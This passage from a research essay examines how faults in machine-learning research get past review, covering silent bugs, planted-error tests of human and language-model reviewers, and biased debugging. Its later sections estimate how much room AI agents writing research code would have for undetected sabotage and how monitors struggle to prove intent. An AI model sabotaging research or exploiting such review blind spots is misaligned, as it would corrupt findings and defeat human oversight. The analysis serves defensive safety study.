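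The missing correction made training too abrupt at the start, but it was only part of the cause. Training was also too short, and both teams found that longer training could make the results stable even without the correction. Mosbach and colleagues tested whether small datasets caused the failures by cutting larger datasets to 1,000 examples. Many more runs failed with three passes over the reduced data, but almost none failed with as many training steps as on the full dataset.

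The mistaken explanations had influenced several teams' methods for making BERT's fine-tuning more stable. When Zhang and colleagues retested some of these methods with their improved procedure, the benefits shrank considerably.

### How often papers report uncertainty

Readers can judge whether a difference might be due to chance only if a paper reports how much its results vary. In *Ask Which, Not How Good*, Anand (2026) audited papers that compare systems by having a language model grade their answers. Anand drew 320 papers at random from 628 and found such a comparison in 227. Only 19.8% of the 227 stated whether the researchers had repeated the evaluation, and 45.8% reported any measure of uncertainty. A table caption gives the total as 92 papers, but the percentages only fit 227.

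A language model extracted this information, and a person checked 30 of the papers without seeing the model's output. Their results on repetition differed for only one paper. The 19.8% figure may be too high because it includes papers that ran the comparison twice only to switch the order of the answers being compared.

Anand also estimated the smallest difference that such a benchmark can reliably detect. For MT-Bench, a popular set of 80 questions, it was 0.54 points on a five-point scale when one model did the grading. All 17 improvements on MT-Bench that Anand recovered from published papers were smaller than this, with a median of 0.17. Adding questions would barely lower this threshold, because part of the error comes from a grader's bias toward particular systems, which more questions don't remove. The improvements may still be real, and the estimate depends on Anand's choice of graders,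 which deliberately included some weak or outdated models.

Measurements of noise can also contain silent bugs. When Anand first repeated the grading, the service that passed on the requests had saved the earlier responses and was sending them again. As a result, 99.8% of the repeats returned exactly the same text, which made the graders look perfectly consistent.

Papers that do report uncertainty may understate it. A 95% confidence interval should contain the true value in 95% of experiments. For five-fold cross-validation, researchers usually calculate the interval's margin on either side of the mean by dividing the standard deviation of the five scores by √5 and multiplying by 1.96. Roth checked such intervals on more than 1,700 datasets and found that they contained the target value only 55% of the time.

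The intervals are too narrow partly because 1.96 is too small a multiplier for only five scores. Using the appropriate larger number raised coverage to 70%. The five scores are also not independent, because any two of the models share three-quarters of their training data. In a further comparison, intervals calculated without dividing by √5 reached 87% coverage.

The 55% probably makes the intervals look worse than they are. Roth could not know the true values, so Roth checked the intervals against the model's score on a separate half of each dataset, which is also subject to chance. If that score was about as noisy as the cross-validation estimate, even a perfect 95% interval would contain it only about 83% of the time, which is still far above 55%.

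### Small and large faults

Noise hides a fault mainly when the fault's effect is small compared with the variation between runs. Two bugs weakened fine-tuned baselines in OpenRLHF, and correcting only the averaging fault raised the average score by just 0.8 points. By the formula above, a researcher would need about 18 runs of each version to detect an effect of that size reliably, but Limozin and colleagues had three.

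Correcting the DeepSpeed optimizer bug alone raised the score by 5.1 points, about ten times the standard error of the difference. Three runs were more than enough to detect this, but only with a correct version for comparison. Repeating the faulty program with new seeds gave consistent scores because every run contained the same bugs. Comparing it with verl, the independent framework, made the problem obvious. Limozin and colleagues published this comparison in April 2026, 19 months after the bug entered DeepSpeed.

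Other researchers may have seen a symptom of the faulty training without recognising it. They reported that Llama-3.1-8B could not follow the full instructions used for Qwen, so they gave it a simpler prompt. After correct fine-tuning, the model followed the full instructions without difficulty.

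## Tests of how many planted errors reviewers find

Repeating an experiment does not expose a fault that every run shares, so someone has to find it by examining the work. Nobody can tell from ordinary peer review how often reviewers find such faults, because the number they miss is unknown. Researchers therefore plant known errors in a paper, send it to reviewers and measure recall, the share of planted errors that the reviewers report. Several of these tests do not measure false alarms, which takes an extra step such as having reviewers also check a copy without the planted errors.

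### Journal reviewers

The classic trials took place at medical journals. In a 1998 paper, Godlee and colleagues reported adding eight weaknesses to a manuscript that a journal had accepted and sending it to 420 reviewers. The 221 who replied commented on an average of two. According to *Peer review* (Smith, 1997), an editorial about an early presentation of the trial, nobody spotted more than five and 16% spotted none. The trial tested whether reviewers do better when they don't know who wrote a paper, or when they have to sign their reports. Neither made a significant difference.

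Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008), in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, ran a larger trial with 607 reviewers for the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. They randomly assigned the reviewers to face-to-face training, a self-taught course or no training, and sent them all the same three papers, the first before any training. Each paper contained nine major and five minor errors of method. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training had only a slight effect. Cochrane, an organisation that assesses medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and also concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

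These counts may understate what the reviewers noticed, since a reviewer who has found one fatal flaw has little reason to list the others. That cannot fully explain the low counts, because reviewers who did not recommend rejection found fewer errors than those who did. Reviewers most often caught a biased method of assigning patients to treatments, but fewer than 40% of those who did not recommend rejection mentioned it.

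Journals usually send a paper to more than one reviewer. If each of three reviewers had an independent 30% chance of finding any given error, together they would find about 66% of the errors (1 − 0.7³). The real figure is probably lower because some errors are harder to find than others. If each reviewer had a 50% chance of finding half the errors and a 10% chance of finding the rest, the average would still be 30%, but three reviewers would together find only about 57%.

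The manuscripts in these trials were all medical, and the reviewers had no code to inspect. The trials show that expert reviewers can miss most of the serious errors in a paper, but do not give a detection rate for machine learning.

### Language models that read the paper

*Large language models for automated scholarly paper review* (2025), a survey, describes an early test of automated reviewers in which Liu and Shah planted one error in each of 13 computer-science papers. Language models found seven of the errors.

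The SPOT benchmark uses real errors rather than planted ones. Son, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail*, collected 91 errors from 83 papers in ten fields, keeping only those that the papers' authors had acknowledged. Of the ten models they tested, OpenAI's o3 did best, finding 21.1% of the errors. Of the errors it reported, 6.1% matched one in the benchmark.

The 6.1% probably understates o3's precision, because Son and colleagues counted every flagged error that was not on their list as a false positive. They considered it very unlikely that the models had found real errors outside the list, but Bianchi and colleagues' later results suggest that papers contain many unreported errors.

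Newer systems find far more of the mathematical errors. In *Towards Automating Scientific Review with Google's Paper Assistant Tool*, Jayaram, Tyler and colleagues (2026) tested two approaches on 29 errors in proofs and equations from SPOT. Gemini 3.1 Pro found 55.2% of them with a single request. The Paper Assistant Tool, which divides a paper into sections and has the same model check each in depth, found 89.7%.

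Not all of the rise from 21.1% reflects better models. The 29 errors are of a kind that even o3 was relatively good at finding. Given four attempts, it found 62.6% of SPOT's equation and proof errors. Jayaram and colleagues also graded more leniently, and some of the retraction notices may have been in the newer model's training data. Jayaram and colleagues did not measure false alarms on these papers. When they offered an earlier version to people submitting papers to ICML, a machine-learning conference, 64.8% of the 733 who answered a survey rated its feedback as mostly or entirely factual.

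SPOT provides little evidence about leakage or silent bugs. Only two of its 91 errors concern experimental setup, and Son and colleagues excluded errors that a reader could detect only with outside code or data.

In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) took 15 machine-learning preprints from July 2026, made three copies of each and planted four errors in every copy, for a total of 180 errors. The errors ranged from typos and small changes in a decimal to percentages that add up to more than 100 and an abstract that contradicts the results. The reviewers also received a clean copy of each paper.

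GPT-5.5 with detailed instructions found the most errors, 81.1%. Bianchi and colleagues' checker had found 60% in their own test. On the clean copies, nine of GPT-5.5's 69 alarms (13%) were clearly false. With a one-sentence request for a referee report, it found 63.9% of the errors, and 12 of its 131 alarms (9%) were clearly false. Alarms about mathematics were the least reliable, and 67% of those the stronger systems raised on the clean machine-learning papers were false. Language models did most of the grading, and a person checked the detection results for only one paper.

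OpenReviewer-8B did much worse, finding 1.7% of the errors, though it was trained to write reviews on about 79,000 reviews of machine-learning conference papers. Because the model is small, its result is weak evidence of how well human reviewers find errors, but it shows that a model can learn to write like a reviewer without learning to find most errors.

Missing information is harder to notice than a wrong statement. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers, some of them by deleting text. The best system found 71, and all the systems together found 93. The seven that every system missed were all deletions. One removed the statement that the researchers had reported every measure and exclusion, and its absence should prompt a reviewer to ask whether any went unreported. Reviewers checking for leakage often have to ask about missing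 information too, because many papers do not say whether the researchers split their data before preprocessing it. Litvak did not measure false alarms, though the best system made 512 comments to find its 71 errors.

Language models can detect leakage when asked about it. In *Can Large Language Models Detect Methodological Flaws?*, Varga (2026) gave six models the flawed 2021 paper on drones that recognise distress gestures. All six flagged that the same people were probably in both the training and test sets.

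This is weak evidence about ordinary reviewing, because Varga's prompt asked whether the procedure was free from data leakage and told the models where to look. The test also included no sound paper for comparison, so it cannot show how often the models would wrongly report leakage. Some of the signs the models cited, such as nearly identical training and test curves, would also appear if the task were easy and the split correct.

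### Access to logs and code

Even a careful reviewer cannot find some faults from the paper alone. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025), in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, studied two AI systems that run experiments and write papers about them. In one run, a system was given a dataset but made up its own to save time, and its paper did not mention the change.

Luo and colleagues then had a language model check such projects for four faults, including leakage and choosing results by their test scores. Its accuracy was 51%, about chance, when it had only the paper, and 74% when it also had the logs and code. Its F1 score, which combines precision and recall, rose from 0.48 to 0.75. The prompts specified which fault to look for, so a reviewer with the same files but no such hint might do worse.

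Zubeldia and colleagues also tested Claude Code, an agent that can run programs and download papers. It found 34.4% of the errors in the machine-learning papers with the one-sentence request and 73.3% with detailed instructions. Records from a parallel test on astrophysics papers help to explain the gap. With the short request, the agent only read the paper and replied, while with the detailed instructions it wrote and ran 21 scripts. It did not download a cited paper to check a claim in either case.

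Diligence can therefore matter at least as much as access. Given the same detailed instructions but no tools, the underlying model found 72.2% of the errors in the machine-learning papers, almost as many as the agent. But these errors were all in the text, and the agent did not have the code for the original experiments. Detailed instructions can help a reviewer find errors in the text, but finding an undisclosed dataset requires the logs or code.

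### Checking code, results and data

*What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (Dong, 2026) compared language models with simpler automatic checks on code, results and data. The code was a language model's attempts at SciCode problems. For the results, Dong took 74 correct calculations, each with its program, run log, results file and short report, and made a faulty version of each. In 49 of the faulty versions, the files were inconsistent with one another, and in the other 25, the same wrong number appeared in every file. The data were small tables of physical measurements, half of which had a planted fault. The table shows how often each check raised an alarm.

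| Material | Check | Faulty items flagged | Clean items flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific code | Language model | 59 of 81 (73%) | 54 of 150 (36%) |
| Results that disagree between files | Automatic comparison of files | 49 of 49 | 0 of 74 |
| Results that are wrong in every file | Automatic comparison of files | 0 of 25 | 0 of 74 |
| Results that are wrong in every file | Language model | 23 of 25 | 12 of 74 |
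| Data tables | Fixed rules | 92 of 140 | 0 of 140 |
| Data tables | Language model | 65 of 140 | 4 of 140 |
| Data tables | Either | 112 of 140 | 4 of 140 |

Comparing files cannot reveal a number that is wrong in all of them. The language model usually found such errors by working out the answer from the code, although two of its 23 detections relied on faulty calculations. Dong also reran the programs and compared their output with the reports. This check missed four of the 74 faults because the outputs were close to zero and the comparison allowed too large a difference. Rerunning worked here only because the programs were correct and the errors were added afterwards.

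The language model was poor at finding faults spread over many rows of data. It flagged none of the 20 tables with duplicated rows and none of the 20 in which Dong had shuffled the values to be predicted. Both faults also occur in machine-learning experiments, though a short program can find exact duplicates.

The figures for code depend on how Dong described the task. Dong's first prompt gave the whole research problem, although each program solved only one step of it. The model flagged 88% of the faulty programs but also 69% of the correct ones, sometimes because they did not solve the rest of the problem. The table gives the results after Dong reworded the task. Each figure counts a program as flagged if the model objected in any of eight readings. With a single reading, the model flagged 62% of the faulty programs and 20% of the correct ones.

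Even the lower false-alarm rate would be a burden if most code were correct. Suppose 10 programs in 100 are faulty. A single reading would flag about six of them and 18 of the 90 correct programs, so only a quarter of the flagged programs would be faulty. Eight readings would flag one more faulty program but also 14 more correct ones.

Dong examined the 12 supposedly clean results that the model had flagged and found that eight had real defects, such as a wrong unit label, that Dong had introduced by accident. The code labels are also uncertain, because Hu and colleagues showed that SciCode's tests reject some correct solutions.

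### Planted and natural errors

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. In another test by Dong, a language model checked short, general-purpose Python functions. It flagged 90 of 92 functions with a planted defect, and 11 of the same 92 without the defect. But it flagged only 33 of 110 functions that another language model had written incorrectly on its own, and it also flagged 16% of correct functions.

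Planting may not be the only cause of the large gap between 98% and 30%. An earlier set of tests had already removed the more obvious natural defects, and the planted and natural defects came from different programming problems. In many of the natural cases that the model missed, the task description did not make clear what the right answer was.

Researchers can also choose how hard planted errors are to find. The models quickly found all the errors in Litvak's first set, so Litvak replaced them with subtler ones. *FLAWS* (2025) inserted errors that undermine a paper's main claims, and GPT-5 found 39.1% of them, even when it could name ten suspect passages per paper. A detection rate of 39% or 81% therefore depends on the set of errors as well as the reviewer.

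Some planted errors may be harder to find than natural ones. A real leak often produces an implausibly high score, as in the gesture paper. When someone plants an error by editing the text of a finished paper, the scores don't change, so reviewers don't have that clue.

No large published trial appears to have given human machine-learning reviewers code with known errors. The closest evidence comes from studies of doctors and medical researchers reading manuscripts and of language models checking mostly short programs. Neither shows how many silent bugs a conference reviewer would find in a full repository.

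## How far honest error measures the room for sabotage

Honest errors are good evidence that a deliberate fault could get through review, but they give only a rough idea of how large such a fault could be and very little idea of how often one would succeed. The room for sabotage is how far someone could push a research conclusion from the truth without anyone noticing. Nobody can measure it by counting successful sabotage, because successful sabotage looks like ordinary research. Honest errors are a substitute, because some lasted for years even though nobody was trying to hide them.

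### The argument from honest error

1. Honest faults that changed results by a known amount passed review and stayed in use for years.
2. Reviewers see a fault, not the motive behind it, so a deliberate fault that looks the same would meet the same review.
3. The room for sabotage is therefore at least as large as the honest faults that passed.

The argument matters more now that AI systems write much of the code for AI research. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Says Its Team Relies on AI Coding Agents*, by mid-August the research staff were using 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, mostly to write research and infrastructure code. Agents also seem to be taking over debugging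 that colleagues used to help with, and one team has closed its staffed support sessions, so fewer people may be looking at each piece of code. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work agents appear to have finished can still contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

There is strong evidence that large honest faults can go undetected. The civil-war imputation error lasted seven years, and the DeepSpeed optimizer bug, which lowered fine-tuned models' scores by about five points, lasted 19 months. These cases show that sabotage of the same size could also go undetected, but not how likely that is, because nobody counts the faults that colleagues catch before publication. Suppose researchers made 100 faults as serious as the imputation error and colleagues caught 95. The published record would contain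 five, the same number as if researchers had made only five and nobody had caught any. A saboteur's chance of success would be 5% in the first case and 100% in the second.

Tests with planted errors give a better estimate of the odds of catching an error because the number of missed errors is known. Medical reviewers found only about 30% of the major errors planted in a paper, but they had no code to read.

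Honest errors in published papers indicate how much sabotage could get through ordinary academic review. A company worried about sabotage can check work more strictly than a journal does, which should let less through. It can also log everything an AI agent does, which it can rarely do for a person, and in one test an automated checker did much better with logs and code than with the paper alone. The most direct evidence on whether review catches deliberate faults is a 2026 benchmark of altered research code, in which neither language models nor people assisted by them reliably caught the changes (the best AUC was 0.77).

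### Reasons the room may be larger

The record leaves out faults that nobody has found yet, and these are probably harder to find than the known ones. Some may therefore stay hidden longer, or have larger effects, than any fault on record.

A saboteur can also choose what to alter. Honest mistakes happen wherever people slip, and most of those places have little influence on the result. If one honest fault in 20 changes a conclusion, someone who understood the experiment and wanted to change its conclusion could succeed more often. The most damaging honest faults that passed review are therefore a better guide to the room for sabotage than the average honest fault.

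### Reasons the room may be smaller

Many honest errors don't harm a paper's conclusion, so counting them all exaggerates the room for sabotage. In psychology, for example, *Statistical Reporting Errors and Collaboration on Statistical Analyses in Psychological Science* estimates that 63.0% of articles contain at least one wrong p-value, but only 20.5% contain a gross error. The audits of machine-learning papers and code found a similar drop when they counted only the more serious problems.

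A saboteur needs a particular false conclusion, while the record of honest errors includes faults that led to any false conclusion. Suppose an experiment compares ten methods, and a fault makes an inferior method appear best. If each of the nine inferior methods is equally likely to benefit, only one in nine of these faults would suit a saboteur who wanted a specific winner. This partly offsets the saboteur's advantage in being able to choose the fault.

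Variation between runs can hide a small fault, but a small fault can change which of two methods scores higher only when their scores are close. Choosing the slightly worse method then usually does little harm. The harm could be much greater if a decision depends on whether a score passes a fixed threshold, because a small error can then change the decision.

Other researchers often rebuild important results, which can expose faults that rerunning the original code does not. *Many hands make tight work* (Silberzahn and Uhlmann, 2015) describes an example. Silberzahn and Uhlmann had published a finding that people with noble-sounding German surnames, such as König (king), were more likely to have management jobs. Another psychologist, Uri Simonsohn, asked for their data. Rerunning their analysis gave the same answer, but Simonsohn's own analysis, which they came to accept as better, showed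 no connection. They then published a commentary with Simonsohn reporting the new result.

Rebuilding is less decisive when researchers can reasonably disagree about the method. Silberzahn and Uhlmann later gave 29 teams the same football data and asked whether referees were more likely to give red cards to players with darker skin. Twenty teams found a statistically significant link and nine did not. The estimates ranged from a slight tendency in the opposite direction to a strong link. If an outside team had reached a different answer from the original researchers, that alone would not have shown that either had made a mistake. Machine-learning experiments on a fixed benchmark leave researchers fewer choices, so a disagreement is stronger evidence of a mistake, as the comparison between OpenRLHF and verl showed.

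Rebuilding a result also takes time, and people mostly do it for results they care about. It limits how long a false conclusion lasts, but someone may already have acted on that conclusion.

### Why surviving errors tend to please

Researchers look harder for bugs after a disappointing result than after a pleasing one. According to *Effective Communication of Scientific Results* (2024), researchers in experimental computing readily accept a result when a change appears to improve a system's performance, but go back through each step to find out what went wrong when the change appears to make it worse.

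When researchers are more likely to find errors that make a new method look worse than errors that make it look better, the surviving errors favour the method even if the original errors did not. Suppose 100 errors make a method look better than it is and another 100 make it look worse. If researchers find 20% of the flattering errors and 80% of the unflattering ones, 80 flattering and 20 unflattering errors remain, even though everyone acted in good faith.

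In *Introduction to Statistical Issues in Particle Physics*, Barlow describes a similar routine among physicists. They compare a result with accepted theory or earlier experiments, look for a bug if it disagrees, and keep fixing bugs until the agreement is acceptable. They should stop when they honestly believe they have dealt with every substantial error, but agreement makes them stop sooner.

In physics, this biases results towards the accepted value, which may be higher or lower than the truth. Machine-learning researchers usually expect their new method to win, so the bias usually increases the method's lead over the baseline, though not necessarily every score. A bug that weakens the baseline also gives researchers the result they expect, which may be one reason the DeepSpeed bug went unnoticed in papers on mixed training methods. Faults that lower scores can persist too, as those in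 SciCode did.

Ferman and Finamor (2025), in *There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases*, tested the habit in a randomised experiment. Applicants for research jobs at the World Bank analysed data from an invented trial of a teaching programme. They first saw six real studies in which similar programmes had raised test scores, so most expected a positive effect. The notes accompanying the data explained that 99 was the code for a missing test score. Applicants who treated the 99s as real scores at first got a wrong result, which made the programme look helpful in one group and harmful in the other. The correct estimate of the effect was close to zero for both groups.

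Among 788 applicants who had shown they could run the required analysis, only 7.8% spotted the problem when the wrong answer matched their expectations. An unexpected answer raised the rate by about 1.4 percentage points, or 18%. The evidence for this increase is borderline (p = 0.051) and relies mainly on a comparison that Ferman and Finamor added after the experiment. Their planned comparison gave a similar increase of 1.0 points, but was far too uncertain to rule out chance.

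An asymmetry of that size would barely bias the published record. If equal numbers of errors pointed each way, and people caught 7.8% of those that produced expected results and 9.2% of those that produced unexpected ones, 50.4% of the uncaught errors would favor the expected result. A strong bias would require a much larger difference in how hard people look for errors. Such a difference is plausible in real research, where someone with a disappointing result may search for weeks, but the experiment did not test it. Ferman and Finamor also tested expected results, not welcome ones, and they conjecture that their finding extends to welcome results.

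Published errors sometimes strongly favour the authors' hypotheses. *Willingness to Share Research Data* examined 1,148 results that 49 papers had presented as statistically significant. In 49 of these results, the p-value did not match the other reported statistics, and in 47 of those 49 it was too small, which made the evidence look stronger. The sample exaggerates this imbalance because it would not include errors that made significant results look non-significant. *Inaccuracy in the Scientific Record and Open Postpublication Critique*, a review of errors in psychology articles, reports that investigators frequently find errors that favour the authors' hypotheses. Both findings could arise because researchers check disappointing results more carefully for errors, or because they choose which results to publish.

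The strength of the effect in physics is also in doubt. Barlow cites measurements of particle properties that changed significantly over the years, but never by more than one standard deviation. *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* (2023) discusses the histories of four measured quantities and finds no evident experimenter bias in them. The large shifts came when accuracy improved greatly, which suggests that physicists had switched to a better technique.

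The record of honest errors is therefore a better guide to some kinds of sabotage than to others. It contains many examples of methods that looked better than they were, so there is clearly room for that kind of error. A false result that made a good method look useless would disappoint the researchers who developed it, so they would probably check it harder.

In other circumstances, however, a false negative may get less scrutiny. Researchers who give up on an idea often publish nothing, so no reviewer sees the code and no outsider tries to reproduce the result. Honest errors of this kind are therefore largely missing from the record. Sometimes researchers also want a negative result. Ferman and Finamor give the example of a placebo test, which looks for an effect where there should be none. If a bug hides a real effect, the test appears to have passed. The faulty scoring function in *Auditing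 the Audit* produced a false zero of the same kind.

Physicists have a partial remedy called blind analysis. They hide the result while they check the analysis, for example by adding an unknown number to the result, so they cannot tell whether it is the one they hoped for. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015) argue that other fields should use blind analysis more widely. Pleasing and disappointing results would then get the same checks, which should leave less room for false results that researchers hoped for. But *Blind analysis in Physics experiments* warns that hiding results can severely hamper the search for systematic errors. This would be a drawback in machine learning, where an implausibly high score is often the first sign of leakage.

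### Repeated acts

A saboteur who has to act many times is much more likely to be caught than one who acts once. If each act has a 30% chance of detection, a single act has a 70% chance of going undetected. Ten independent acts have about a 3% chance (0.7^10) of all going undetected. On average, reviewers would find three of the ten.

The 3% depends heavily on the acts being independent, and reviewers who share a blind spot will miss the same kind of fault repeatedly. Suppose reviewers are equally likely to be good at finding this kind of fault, with a 50% chance each time, or bad at it, with a 10% chance. The average chance of detection is still 30%, but the chance that all ten acts pass is now (0.5^10 + 0.9^10) ÷ 2, or about 17%.

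It is also hard to say how many acts of sabotage it would take to produce a false conclusion. The civil-war imputation error was a single mistake, yet it affected three papers. The repeated-acts calculation is reassuring about a long series of separate changes, but it gives little reassurance about a single consequential one.

Finding one fault does not expose the campaign either, because a reviewer would probably report it as a bug and the author would fix it, leaving the other nine in place. If each act has a 30% chance of detection, there is an 85% chance that at least two of the ten are detected, but someone would still have to connect them and decide that they were deliberate.

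### Finding a fault and proving intent

If sabotage is rare, most serious flaws will be honest mistakes. Suppose saboteurs have altered one codebase in 1,000, 10% of the rest have a serious flaw, and reviewers find deliberate and accidental flaws equally easily. Among 100,000 codebases, 100 are sabotaged and 9,990 have a serious accidental flaw. A flaw that reviewers find then has about a 1% chance (100 ÷ 10,090) of being deliberate.

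Both rates are assumptions. Ferman and Finamor cite a large replication project that found coding errors in a quarter of recent studies from leading economics and political science journals, but not all of those errors were serious. Nobody knows the rate of sabotage. If one codebase in 100 were sabotaged, the probability would rise to about 9%, and an honest error would still be far more likely.

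Further evidence can raise the probability that a flaw was deliberate, but some of the obvious clues are weak. For example, a flaw may favour the conclusion its author wanted, but honest errors tend to do so too, because researchers debug unwelcome results more thoroughly than welcome ones. If 80% of honest flaws and all deliberate ones favour their authors, this clue raises the probability only from 1.0% to 1.2%.

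Repeated flaws are stronger evidence of sabotage than a single flaw. Suppose one author in 1,000 is a saboteur whose code is always flawed, and every honest author has a 10% chance of a serious flaw in each project. One honest author in 1,000 would have three flawed projects in a row by chance, so an author with that record is about as likely to be honest as to be a saboteur. But some authors are more careless than others. If one honest author in 20 makes a serious mistake in half of all projects, and the rest make fewer so that the average stays at 10%, the probability that an author with the same record is a saboteur falls to about 13%. Repeated flaws are even harder to interpret with AI systems, because copies of one model are likely to share habits and can repeat an honest mistake across many projects.

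Even a full record of an AI system's actions may not show whether an error was honest or sabotage. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave models simulated research tasks with opportunities for sabotage, and used a language model to flag suspicious behaviour. People reviewed a sample of the flagged cases and judged every one a false alarm. In most, the model had given a reasonable justification for a choice that was not the best one. Souly and colleagues thought the models had probably misunderstood the task, but they could not completely rule out sabotage, even though they could examine the models' actions and, for some models, the full written reasoning.

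The UK AI Security Institute later tested four Claude models and found no unprompted sabotage (Kirk, Souly and colleagues, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*). This is evidence about those models' inclination to sabotage research, but it doesn't measure how much room they would have to do so.

The same checks, corrections and independent rebuilds work whether or not someone meant to cause a fault. Kapoor and Narayanan did not need to know why 777 rows of the civil-war data wrongly recorded peace to leave them out and rerun the analysis. Intent matters more in deciding what to check next. After an honest mistake, it makes sense to look for the same mistake in the author's other code and in projects that copied the code. After sabotage, the absence of that fault would not show that the author's other work was sound.
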